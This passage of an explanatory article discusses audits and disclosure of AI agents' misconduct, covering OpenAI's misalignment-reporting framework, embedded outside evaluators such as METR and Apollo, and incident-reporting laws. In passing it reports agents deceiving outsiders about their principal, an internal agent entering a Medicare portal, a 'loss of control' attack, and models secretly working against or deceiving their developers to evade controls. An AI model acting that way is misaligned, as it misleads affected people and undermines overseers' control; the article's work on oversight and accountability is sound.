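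OpenAI published new rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six incident reports. Any employee can flag a case. Investigators then determine what happened, what remains unknown, whether the case affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

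This is a clear improvement on a practice that OpenAI called "ad hoc". But only the third track mentions notifying third parties, so an outsider whose case is complicated could wait indefinitely. The company should tell her as soon as it knows she is affected, whatever it later decides to publish. OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

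A disclosure audit can supply that missing rate if the organisation publishes the sizes of the log and the sample, the failures, the number of people who did not reply, and any contacts found outside the log. The auditor's working papers need to support these figures. This does not work if managers can change what counts as a failure after seeing the results, so the auditor should set the definition before drawing the sample.

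### Who should do the audit

No type of auditor is best on every count:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Can search everything the organisation holds | Answers to the managers whose agents it checks | Needs the organisation's approval |
| Paid outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | May want to keep the client | Depends on the contract |
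| Embedded outside evaluator | Potentially close to an employee's | Stronger if it takes no money from the company, but the company still chooses it | Usually subject to redactions |

An internal team should do the urgent work, because it can stop an agent and write to the people affected on the same day. An outsider should choose the sample and decide what the public learns. The outsider should also conduct the interviews, because someone deceived by an agent may not want to talk to the organisation responsible for it. A two-person consultancy has no internal team and no use for an embedded evaluator. Its clients could require it to keep the records and pay for an outside auditor, though the drug company would have its own reasons to prefer a mild report.

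Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised this access in September. On 29 September both companies also signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits.

Anthropic first named as an evaluator the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays and with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic's agreement with the nonprofit METR is stronger. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic cannot veto their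 findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

Even METR's access would not allow a full disclosure audit, because it excludes customer data. METR could examine what Anthropic's own agents told people, but not what a customer's Claude-based agent wrote to a postdoc. The customer would have to commission that audit.

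OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company studying whether models could secretly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest current training run. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

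This falls short of what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none will check whether it follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the article's account of the terms.

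The rules on publication differ too. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

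An auditor would most want to ask about those models, since the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal. METR's study could reveal similar cases because it includes samples of what agents did during training and testing. But none of the four projects is meant to establish what agents told outsiders or whether the company informed the people affected.

Auditors also need access for long enough to make use of it. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An auditor checking disclosure in 10,000 emails has an easier job, if she can take a proper sample and read it herself.

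### Whom the law requires a company to tell

The laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to report serious incidents to a public authority. An agent that hides its principal from a scientist would rarely cause such an incident.

| Rules | What the company must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
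| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A state office |

None of the three requires the company to tell the affected person. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki posts fit none of the EU code's categories cleanly. The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's definition includes deception only where a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, so deceiving a maintainer or a postdoc does not count.

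The duties to bring in outsiders are also limited. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU code generally calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, but this covers how dangerous a model is, not what deployed agents told people. Illinois has a separate measure on audits and incident reports, SB 315. Compliance elsewhere may not satisfy it, so developers would need to check its text and start date.

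Courts may obtain records that reporting rules do not cover. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Data protection law does more for the individual. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must tell people directly about a breach of their personal data if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. If an outsider persuaded Dana Reeve to forward its mailbox, the consultancy or its client might have to warn the people whose letters were in it. The duty would not cover the postdoc's bacterial sequences, because they are not personal data.

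The same regulation applies even if nothing has gone wrong. If an organisation gets someone's address from another source in order to write to her, it must normally tell her, no later than the first message, who is responsible for using her data and why. The drug company decided why the agents should write to scientists, so it may be the responsible party, and the consultancy may then have to name it. The regulation covers organisations in the EU and some outside it that offer services to people there. Where it applies, an auditor can check whether the first email names the responsible party.
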